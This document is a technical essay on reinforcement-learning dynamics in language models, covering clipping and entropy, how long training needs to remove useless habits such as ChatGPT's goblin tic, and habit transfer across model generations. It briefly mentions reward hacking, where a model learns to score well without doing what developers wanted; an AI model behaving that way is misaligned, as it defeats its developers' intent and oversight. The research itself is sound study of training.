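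Mao and colleagues also trained a later OLMo version on questions made of random tokens. When the prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent in every run. The questions had no answers to learn, so training must have changed how readily the model used abilities it already had, and it did so only when the prompts included the instruction.

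### What clipping does to entropy

Entropy is a better measure of this bias than accuracy, because it falls when common choices become more common. Accuracy is an indirect measure, since a model can become more repetitive without getting more answers right.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, measured entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards. They copied most of Shao and colleagues' settings, with 16 attempts per problem, a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping can therefore change the direction of a run, even though it affected only about one token in a thousand.

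Part of their explanation for the rise comes from a mathematical model with two options, one of which has probability β. After each group of attempts, the model multiplies each option's old probability by

exp(ηÃ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here η is the step size. Ã is the sum of the advantages of the attempts that chose the option, divided by the number of attempts in the group and by the option's old probability. Chen and colleagues proved that, with random rewards, small steps and no clipping, entropy falls on average if

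1 + (1 − 2β) × ln(β/(1 − β))

is positive, and rises if it is negative. It is positive when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, and negative outside that range.

The average change in the logit is zero in this model, so training doesn't pull the logits of very common habits back toward the middle. Average entropy still changes because equal steps up and down in the logit change entropy by different amounts. Suppose a habit occurs 90 percent of the time and its logit is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.5. Its rate becomes 94 or 85 percent, and the average entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.48 bits. A habit that starts at 60 percent moves to 71 or 48 percent, and the average entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.93 bits. The same two cutoffs apply to any method that makes small, unbiased changes to the logit, including REINFORCE.

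The size of the changes depends on the update rule. Chen and colleagues' rule divides by the old probability, which makes the logit noisier as a habit approaches certainty. When the habit's probability is 99 percent, the variance of each change is about 25 times as large as at 50 percent, whereas under REINFORCE it is about one twenty-fifth as large. A nearly certain habit would therefore weaken much faster under Chen and colleagues' rule than under REINFORCE. Real training takes a few gradient steps with an optimizer that rescales them, so neither rule describes it exactly.

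Language models often have the lopsided probabilities for which the formula predicts a rise in entropy. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training questions to estimate a general version of the formula, which predicted a rise for 358 of the questions. This is consistent with their unclipped runs, but the estimate treats a whole answer as a single choice, and 64 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write.

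*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considers the upper and lower clipping limits separately. The upper limit stops tokens with positive advantages from becoming more likely. Mostly rare tokens reach it, because a rare token's probability can grow by 20 percent without much change in the others. The upper limit therefore keeps rare tokens rare, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops tokens with negative advantages from becoming less likely, which protects rare tokens and raises entropy.

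With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. One reason may be that the limits are not symmetric on a logarithmic scale. A probability reaches the upper limit when its logarithm has risen by 0.18, and the lower limit when its logarithm has fallen by 0.22.

The direction of these effects depends on how the policy distributes probability among tokens. Park and colleagues' proof assumes that one token is far more likely than all the others combined, which is common in trained models. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90 percent at 78 percent of positions before reinforcement learning, and at 92 percent of positions after 360 steps. When they trained a randomly initialized model, which chose nearly uniformly among tokens, clipping had no consistent effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

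The proof covers a simplified model that stores a separate set of probabilities for each situation, so Park and colleagues also tested clipping in a real network. They gave a Qwen model one ordinary update, made four identical copies, and changed only the clipping in the next update. Alone, the upper limit lowered average entropy by 0.0016 and the lower limit raised it by 0.0005. Each effect had the same direction when the other limit was on. Because the copies used the same attempts and optimizer state, drift can't account for the difference.

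They also trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on random rewards, and entropy fell in all three families. This helps explain why Shao and colleagues saw gains mostly in Qwen. Training may make all these models more repetitive, but it raises a model's accuracy only if the behavior it repeats is useful.

Real rewards add another source of falling entropy, because the model also learns to avoid wrong answers. Park and colleagues found that removing the upper limit raised entropy under random rewards. Under real rewards, entropy still fell, but less than it did with the limit. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports a larger effect in a model trained on programming problems. Entropy fell steadily with both limits at 0.2, but when the upper limit was 0.28, it began to rise and the model did much better on the test problems.

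### The dispute over the gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. They removed its effect by switching it off and, in two other setups, by changing the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. None of these runs showed the same steady improvement over about 650 steps, although other unclipped runs improved or got worse by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their original paper, but their February 2026 revision states that clipping can amplify behavior the model already favors.

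Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their model sometimes got worse with clipping and often improved without it, and they concluded that clipping doesn't cause the gains. In support, they show that with their settings, the rest of the objective, which they call the raw term, is typically at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

That comparison can't show whether there is an important bias, because it measures size and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the raw term is as likely to favor a habit as to oppose it, so its cumulative effect grows in proportion to the square root of the number of updates. The effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the whole correction favored the same habit and were 17 times smaller than the raw term, its cumulative effect would match the raw term's after about 300 updates, since 17 squared is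 289. If only a tenth of the correction were consistent, this would take about 29,000 updates.

Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation: strong models have fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They found gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, while a weaker Qwen model gained less. Fewer wrong answers could make training less erratic, but the average update would still not favor right answers, because a random reward gives them an average advantage of zero however many there are. Mao and colleagues' experiment is also hard to explain this way, because their two models learned from identical attempts and rewards but had different gains.

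Some of the conflict may come from differences in the experiments. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, Shao and colleagues did not, and Qwen's accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt. Oertell and colleagues used one-fifth the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The smaller updates make their flat curves for RLOO and REBEL less surprising, although the curves for PPO and GRPO did move in the same study.

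Researchers also disagree about whether Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's original training data probably included widely used tests, and that only accurate rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards still worked when the model had not seen the test problems, if it was already good at the task. Mao and colleagues also saw gains on newly generated problems. Memorized answers are one kind of common behavior that training could amplify, so this dispute is mainly about why accuracy rises and has less bearing on whether clipping favors common behavior.

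There is much more agreement about entropy, which fell with clipping in both Chen and colleagues' experiments and Park and colleagues'.

### Rare and common habits

When a habit doesn't affect reward, the direction of clipping's bias depends on how common the habit already is. If the model repeats "okay" in 20 percent of episodes, clipping tends to favor the 80 percent without it, so it helps rare accidental habits wash out. If random drift makes the habit appear in well over half of episodes, or it was already that common before reinforcement learning, clipping tends to make it more common.

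This differs from drift under REINFORCE, where a neutral habit at 90 percent is as likely to gain as to lose on the logit scale. Clipping makes a gain somewhat more likely, and the habit's past luck then influences its future, as in Pólya's urn. A habit that slightly lowers reward might therefore persist, because the difference in reward would have to outweigh the bias as well as the noise. Existing measurements don't show how large that difference would have to be.

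The KL penalty opposes the bias but may be too weak to cancel it. Park and colleagues included the penalty and still saw entropy fall under random rewards. Developers can reduce the bias more directly by raising the upper limit or by making only one update per batch. With one update per batch, a habit that makes no difference on any problem is subject only to drift.

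## Whether training lasts long enough to remove a useless habit

If a habit lowers reward even slightly, the average REINFORCE update makes it less likely. But this effect can be much smaller than the noise in the updates, so a habit may survive only because the training run was too short to remove it.

### How many episodes a small cost needs

Suppose a habit with probability p lowers expected reward by c, and let s be the standard deviation of the reward around the baseline. As long as p changes little, n episodes lower the logit by an average of

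αcp(1 − p)n

and the random changes over those episodes have a standard deviation of

αs√(p(1 − p)n)

The pull grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the pull wins eventually. It reaches twice the noise when

n = 4s²/(c²p(1 − p))

By then, the habit would be more common than at the start in only about 2 percent of runs. The table gives n for a model that solves half of its problems (s = 0.5).

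| Cost to expected reward | Habit at 50% | Habit at 20% | Habit at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 62,500 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 4 million | 6.3 million | 101 million |

The number of episodes needed to remove a habit is inversely proportional to the square of the harm it does, so a habit that is a tenth as harmful takes a hundred times as many episodes to remove. Removal also takes longer when a habit is rare, because few episodes contain it, and when it is nearly universal, because few episodes lack it.

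The learning rate cancels because it multiplies the pull and the noise equally. The batch size also cancels, because n counts episodes, not updates. A training rule that uses only final scores therefore needs as many episodes as an ordinary experiment would. Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy at two standard errors takes 20,000 attempts with the habit and 20,000 without it.

A more accurate baseline reduces the number of episodes needed. In the earlier example of easy and hard problems, with success rates of 90 and 10 percent, using a separate baseline for each problem, as GRPO does, lowers s from 0.5 to about 0.3. The one-point habit then needs 14,400 episodes instead of 40,000.

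The learning rate affects how far the habit has fallen by the time the pull overtakes the noise, but not when that happens. After 40,000 episodes with α = 0.01, a one-point habit has typically dropped from 50 percent to about 27 percent. With α = 0.001, it has dropped only to about 47.5 percent. If each update matched its average, the habit would take about 130,000 episodes to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent at the higher rate and 1.3 million at the lower one. These values of α can't be compared with the learning rates that developers report for language models, often about 0.000001, because each update to a language model changes a huge number of parameters.

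### How long real runs are

Published runs are long enough to remove a one-point habit but often too short to remove a much smaller one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses the step-460 version of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with 1,024 attempts per step. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of models that use search tools, describes a 500-step run with 1,280 attempts per step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step.

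The next table gives the smallest loss of accuracy whose pull would reach twice the noise by the end of each run, found by rearranging the formula. The values assume plain REINFORCE, s = 0.5 and a habit that starts at 50 percent.

| Run | Episodes | Habit possible in every episode | Habit possible in one episode in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 471,000 | 0.29 points | 9.2 points |
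| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 0.25 points | 7.9 points |
| R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 0.09 points | 2.7 points |

The last column is for habits that appear only in rare situations. If a habit appears only in questions about tax law, and those make up one episode in 1,000, the other 999 have no direct effect on it. Removing a one-point habit would then take 40 million episodes in total, about eight times as many as R1-Zero had.

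Lucky coincidences are just as rare in those situations, so the habit hardly drifts either. It stays about as frequent as when it first appeared, whether the model picked it up from its initial training text or from training on other kinds of problems. So a long run can remove useless habits on common tasks and leave the model's behavior on uncommon ones almost unchanged.

When problems share parameters, training on common problems where a habit lowers reward may remove it everywhere. But sharing can also make a habit slower to remove. Suppose repeating "okay" lowers accuracy by ten points on one problem in 100 and makes no difference on the rest. If the model can adjust the habit separately for those problems, removing it takes 400 of them, or 40,000 episodes in all. If a single logit controls the habit everywhere, the habit lowers average accuracy by only a tenth of a point, and the same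 formula gives four million episodes.

### When the learning rate falls or training stops

When training stops, the model keeps whatever habits it has at that moment, though further training could change them. If it repeats "okay" in 35 percent of its answers, it will keep doing so in about 35 percent of similar answers for as long as people use that model.

A falling learning rate has a similar effect before the run ends. If the learning rate changes from episode to episode, the n in the comparison of pull and noise becomes

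(Σα)²/Σα²

which equals the number of episodes when α is constant and is smaller otherwise. A learning rate that falls in a straight line to zero makes a run worth three quarters of its episodes. A cosine schedule, which falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, makes it worth two thirds if it ends at zero. Both schedules also halve the total distance that the pull moves the logit.

With the step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from the classical convergence theorems, 40,000 episodes provide only as much evidence as 76 episodes at a constant rate. The pull on a one-point habit would take about 10¹¹¹ episodes to reach twice the noise. Kushner and Clark's version of the guarantee, given in *Stochastic approximation*, includes no time limit, so it gives little reason to expect that a slightly harmful habit will be gone by the end of a real run.

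Developers don't use such steep schedules for this kind of training, and some don't lower the learning rate at all. The mathematics run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* kept it constant. Others lower it to keep training from collapsing. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained at a constant rate improved until about step 200, then collapsed and was earning almost no reward by step 280. A cosine schedule that ended at 15 percent of the peak rate avoided the collapse. The collapse occurred in one run with a compact fine-tuning method, so a constant rate may be safe in other setups.

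A habit that a model picks up late has less time to disappear. At a constant learning rate, a habit that appears halfway through a run has half of the run's total pressure to remove it left, and one that appears 90 percent of the way through has a tenth. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, those shares drop to a quarter and a hundredth. The falling rate also weakens the effect of late accidental reinforcement, so fewer new habits should form near the end. A habit that appears late for another reason, such as a new reward, is the greater danger.

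DeepSeek began rewarding R1 with scores from a model of human preferences only in the last 400 steps of its final 1,700-step training stage. If the batch size was still 512, that left about 200,000 episodes to remove any accidental habit that formed on the prompts introduced with this reward. DeepSeek kept this part short because more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the developers wanted. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the larger models trained for only 500 steps, partly because longer training had become unstable.

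### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins is the best-documented case of a useless habit that outlasted several rounds of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for one of the chatbot's optional personalities.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

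ChatGPT mentioned goblins much more often after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The "Nerdy" personality, which included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

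The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behavior.

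The spread was less even among actual users. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* cites an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881 percent in the Nerdy personality, 737 percent in Quirky and 453 percent in Cynical, but barely changed or fell slightly in Professional and Efficient. The prompts for Professional and Efficient probably call for a style that doesn't suit goblins, so they may have suppressed the habit without removing it.

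OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have carried the tic into later models. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The tic then appears more often in the model's outputs, some of which are used for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

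OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. They dropped because OpenAI had stopped using the personality's prompt, so the decline doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out examples that contained creature words.

These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

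The grader for the Nerdy personality scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins, so ordinary selection made the word common within that personality. The case is therefore not evidence that a neutral word can spread through noise alone.

The goblin case is good evidence about what happens after a model picks up a habit. Outside the Nerdy personality, OpenAI identified no reward that favored goblins, but training didn't eliminate them. One possible reason is that the pull against a rare word takes too long to stand out from the noise. By the formula, if a word appears in one response in 1,000 and lowers that response's expected reward by 0.01, the pull against it takes about ten million episodes to reach twice the noise.

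### How habits pass to later models

A habit can outlast the training run that produced it when the model's outputs are reused for training. DeepSeek reused outputs twice while developing R1. It first collected reasoning from R1-Zero, had people correct it, and included it in R1's initial training examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, it sampled new answers from the resulting model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts this second collection at about 600,000 reasoning examples, all with correct answers, plus about 200,000 examples of other kinds.

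According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek then restarted from the original base model instead of continuing with the one it had just trained. This discarded every change to the parameters, so a habit could reach the final R1 only through the examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Alibaba used much the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo 7B.

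Training a model only on its correct answers does little to remove useless habits. A neutral habit is equally common among right and wrong answers, so the filter leaves its rate unchanged. With 600,000 examples, sampling noise is tiny, so a model that imitates them accurately would show the habit at almost exactly the old rate. Even a slightly harmful habit would fade slowly. If it appears in half of all answers and lowers accuracy from 50 percent to 49, it appears in 49.5 percent of the correct ones, and reducing it to 10 percent would take more than 100 rounds of filtering and retraining.

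By the same reasoning, imitation alone shouldn't make a habit more common. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models traits such as superstitious optimism, flattery and a mystical, emotional tone. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and with enough data the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 rounds.

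Traits occasionally grew stronger, but small changes to the experiment could eliminate the growth. Superstitious optimism increased when the initial trait came from 24 examples, but with 26 it almost disappeared within six rounds. When Roe and colleagues repeated the original experiment ten times with new random seeds, the increase never recurred. In another version, where models trained on freely written documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

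Growth became reliable under direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. Each round trained the latest model to favor its own answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly eliminated the growth. The experiments were small, with at most a few thousand examples per round in the cases described here. They suggest that copying outputs would have been enough to preserve the habit in OpenAI's loop, but that increasing it required the Nerdy reward or some other preference for goblins.

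A habit may pass from one model to the next even when its visible signs are filtered out of the training data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and had each one write number sequences. They discarded any output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

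The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their immediate successors did so in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent, even though none of the later models had trained on any text about owls. In 300 answers, the original model never mentioned owls. The decline slowed, and ten generations were too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero.

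This result is narrow because Vo and colleagues used only three chains, all starting from the same base model, and chose two of them because the first models in those chains produced a lot of usable data. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, and cite earlier work in which this kind of transfer disappeared when training changed the whole model. The result is still a reason to check the next model directly, even after removing every "goblin" from its training data.

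### Removing a habit that someone has noticed

Those who expect useless habits to fade can answer that developers can train for longer, filter the data or add a penalty instead of waiting for the average update to remove a habit.

Longer training is the weakest of these remedies. It puts no pressure on a neutral habit, removes a nearly neutral one slowly, and can cause the instability and reward hacking that made developers stop training. A penalty works much faster because the number of episodes needed falls with the square of the reward the habit loses. If a habit appears 50 percent of the time, subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever it appears reduces the episodes needed from 40,000 to fewer than 400. Even if the habit appears 1 percent of the time, a penalty of that size would need only about 10,000 episodes.

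DeepSeek used a remedy of this kind when it added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. Companies can also act quickly after release. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026 and replaced it three days later with a version that repeated itself less (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*).

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* similarly predicts that developers can usually overcome an easily noticed, well-defined behavior by creating training data against it, but that abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly from one model to the next.

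All of these remedies except longer training require someone to notice the habit. In OpenAI's case, anyone could search for the word, and a great many users might complain about it. Even so, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality about four months after its first measurements, and in that time it began training another model with the same habit. OpenAI usually traces a fault to a specific change by looking for a drop in a test score or a jump in a training measure, but the tic had caused neither. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies may train a model for months before discovering an unwanted behavior of this kind.

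Subtler habits are harder to find. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for, so identifying one requires comparing many answers with writing that serves a similar purpose, as well as counting words. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

A test can also miss a habit if its prompt differs from the one used in training. Vo and colleagues asked their tenth-generation models the same animal questions without the default system prompt, the standing instructions that had been present throughout training. None of the 180 answers mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-preferring models on every question. When the researchers restored the default prompt, the models mentioned owls again.

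## Whether the agent keeps trying to do without the habit

An agent can learn that a habit is unnecessary only from attempts that leave it out. If a model repeats "okay" in 99 percent of its attempts, a thousand attempts include only about ten without the word. Ten attempts give the success rate to within about 16 percentage points, far too rough to show that the word lowers accuracy by one point. Training can also make attempts without the word rarer, because a model tends to try fewer alternatives once it finds something that works.

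### Slow unlearning at high rates

When a habit lowers expected reward by c, its logit falls by an average of αcp(1 − p) per episode. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent, so the pull is about 25 times weaker on the nearly certain habit. Adding up these average changes gives the number of episodes that the habit needs to fall from a logit of θ to 50 percent:

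(2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ))/(αc)

At high rates, e^θ is by far the largest term. It equals p/(1 − p), the number of attempts with the habit for each attempt without it, so if the alternative is ten times rarer, the return takes roughly ten times as long. The table uses α = 0.1 and c = 0.01.

| Rate of the habit | Pull compared with 50% | Episodes to return to 50% | Chance that all 16 attempts in a group show the habit |
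|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 13,000 | 19% |
| 99% | 4% | 108,000 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 1 million | 98% |

A habit that starts at 99.9 percent takes about 900,000 of the million episodes to fall to 99 percent. These figures describe the average path, and a single run could return much sooner or much later.

The last column matters for GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so if every attempt repeats "okay", the changes to the word's logit cancel exactly, whatever rewards the attempts earned. When the habit appears in 99 percent of attempts, the net change comes entirely from the 15 percent of groups in which at least one attempt lacks the word.

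A group also produces no update if all its attempts earn the same reward. When a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, this happens in at least 44 percent of groups. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and several universities that keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers. More groups then provide information about the answers, but a group in which every attempt has the habit still can't show whether the habit helps.

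Slow unlearning is a particular problem when a behavior becomes harmful only after it has hardened, as the repeated word would if developers introduced a length penalty late in training. In *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg (2021) studied agents with hardened behaviors, including some whose environment changed after they had settled on a policy. Agents trained with the usual policy gradient needed many updates to recover. Garg proposed a different estimator that uses noise in the rewards and errors in the baseline to push the agent away from near-certainty, and agents trained with it recovered faster. In a small test environment, the new estimator did less well when the rewards had no noise.

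### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning often makes language models much less random. In the extreme case, called entropy collapse, a model almost always makes the same choices. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and programming without adding anything to keep entropy up. On average, 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90 percent.

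Across these runs, a simple curve described the relation between a model's performance R and its entropy H:

R = b − a·e^H

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Performance can't rise above b − a, its value at zero entropy, so Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward until its entropy runs out.

They attribute the decline in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and it rises when unlikely tokens have higher advantages. In a run with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and no reuse of batches, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on problems the model found easy, where its likely choices were more often right.

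For a single yes-or-no choice under REINFORCE, the average change in entropy is, to a first approximation, proportional to

−θ[p(1 − p)]²D

where D is again the difference that the behavior makes to expected reward. For a neutral habit, D is zero and so is the change. For a common habit that slightly lowers reward, D is negative and entropy rises. The mechanism therefore narrows the choices that affect reward and leaves neutral ones alone, as long as they share no parameters with the others. In a real network they do share parameters, and clipping can favor common tokens even when they earn nothing extra.

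A few tokens account for much of the effect. On the first training step, the 0.02 percent of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports a similar imbalance over 50 steps in a smaller reasoning model.

A fall in average entropy is thus weak evidence that any particular habit has hardened. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per answer and is certain of every token except one, where it repeats "okay" 35 percent of the time. Its average entropy is less than 0.001 bits per token, but it still doesn't repeat the word in most attempts.

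*DAPO* provides more direct evidence. In early runs with ordinary GRPO and PPO, the sampled responses to some problems became nearly identical. Nearly identical responses have nearly identical useless parts, so on those problems the model had largely stopped varying its neutral choices.

*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that such losses compound because each update uses samples from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. Recent training runs still have this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

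### How well the remedies work

*DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that the probability of rare tokens can rise faster. A token with a probability of 1 percent can then reach 1.28 percent in one batch instead of 1.2 percent. If every batch pushed it to the limit, it would reach 50 percent after 16 batches instead of 22. But training can reinforce a token only after the model samples it, so a higher limit doesn't help an alternative that never appears.

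The higher limit raised entropy and made the responses more varied. It also improved the model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 36 to 38 percent. All the changes in *DAPO* together raised the score from 30 to 50 percent.

An older remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds λ times the policy's entropy to the objective. For a yes-or-no choice, the bonus changes the logit by an average of

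−αλp(1 − p)θ

The bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty toward a reference model that makes the choice by tossing a coin. A habit at 99 percent has a logit of 4.6, so with λ = 0.005 the bonus acts like a penalty of 0.023, more than twice that of the slightly harmful "okay". For a habit at 1 percent, it acts like a reward of the same size. A neutral habit therefore moves toward 50 percent instead of toward its original rate, and the bonus can make a rare quirk more common.

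Cui and colleagues found the bonus hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but made performance worse. *Scaling Up RL* calls a fixed weight "notoriously brittle" and instead tries turning the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target, which must be chosen carefully.

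Cui and colleagues proposed limiting the updates for the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to their probabilities. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with the higher clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov, according to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl.

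Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, made the most thorough recent comparison in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps. GRPO removed nearly 90 percent of the model's entropy. RLOO, which made only one update from each batch, removed considerably less. RLOO can still remove a good deal of entropy when the model's likely choices are already the better ones, because the covariance is then positive.

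The higher clipping limit also preserved entropy, but in some runs entropy rose out of control, so Petrenko and colleagues tried two self-adjusting methods. One changes the upper limit during training, and the other changes the advantages of individual tokens, giving more weight to rare choices that succeed. Both kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they were based on.

Petrenko and colleagues conclude that rounding error may have caused some of the entropy collapse in earlier reports. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which makes the measured probability ratios slightly too high on average. Tokens that are becoming more likely then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens that are becoming less likely reach the lower limit too late. With more precise numbers, the same method that had lost entropy on AppWorld gained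 it instead. This result weakens the case that collapse is inevitable, though the covariance would still lower entropy in an exact calculation.

Researchers disagree about how much entropy matters for performance. In Petrenko and colleagues' runs, models that kept more entropy throughout training did better on the test problems, especially on AppWorld. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship varied greatly between tasks, so entropy was not a reliable guide to performance. It also found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

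None of these studies tested whether more entropy removes a useless habit. In the closest experiment, Petrenko and colleagues trained a model on one of two tasks and then switched it to the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models that had kept their entropy continued to explore and improve. This result, averaged over three runs, held whichever task came first. A model that has stopped trying alternatives is therefore slower to learn new behavior, and presumably slower to drop old behavior too.

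### Committing too early

Theorists studied this problem in much simpler agents before it became a concern for language models. Chung and colleagues (2021) showed that the choice of baseline can make an agent commit to an action too early, even though a baseline doesn't change the average update. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) builds on this result.

Under the REINFORCE rule, if all rewards are positive and the baseline is zero, any action the agent takes becomes more likely, even if the alternative would have earned more. An early run of one action therefore makes the agent more likely to keep choosing it. If the baseline is higher than any reward, whatever the agent does becomes less likely, so it soon tries something else.

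Later in 2021, Mei, Dai and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the analysis to any number of actions. They compared the ordinary policy gradient with the natural gradient, which learns much faster if the agent knows the exact gradient. When the agent has to estimate the gradient from its own choices, the natural gradient without a baseline divides the reward by the probability of the chosen action and adds the result to that action's logit.

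Suppose a habit earns a reward of 0.8, doing without it earns 1, and the agent starts out choosing each half the time. With a step size of 1, choosing the habit once raises the probability of choosing it again to 83 percent. A second choice raises it to 93 percent, and a third to 97 percent. The alternative becomes unlikely so quickly that the agent has about a 36 percent chance of never trying it, in which case it never receives the higher reward.

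The ordinary policy gradient avoids this because its updates shrink near certainty. Mei and colleagues measure the difference by supposing an agent takes the same action forever. If the probability of doing anything else falls in proportion to 1/t^k after t updates, k is the algorithm's committal rate. If k is greater than 1, the agent may stop trying other actions for good. The committal rate is 1 for the ordinary policy gradient and infinite for the natural gradient.

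From this they derived a trade-off between speed and certainty. An algorithm with no outside information about which action is best can be certain to find it eventually, but only if its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes that each action always earns the same reward and that one action is better than all the others, so it doesn't cover neutral habits.

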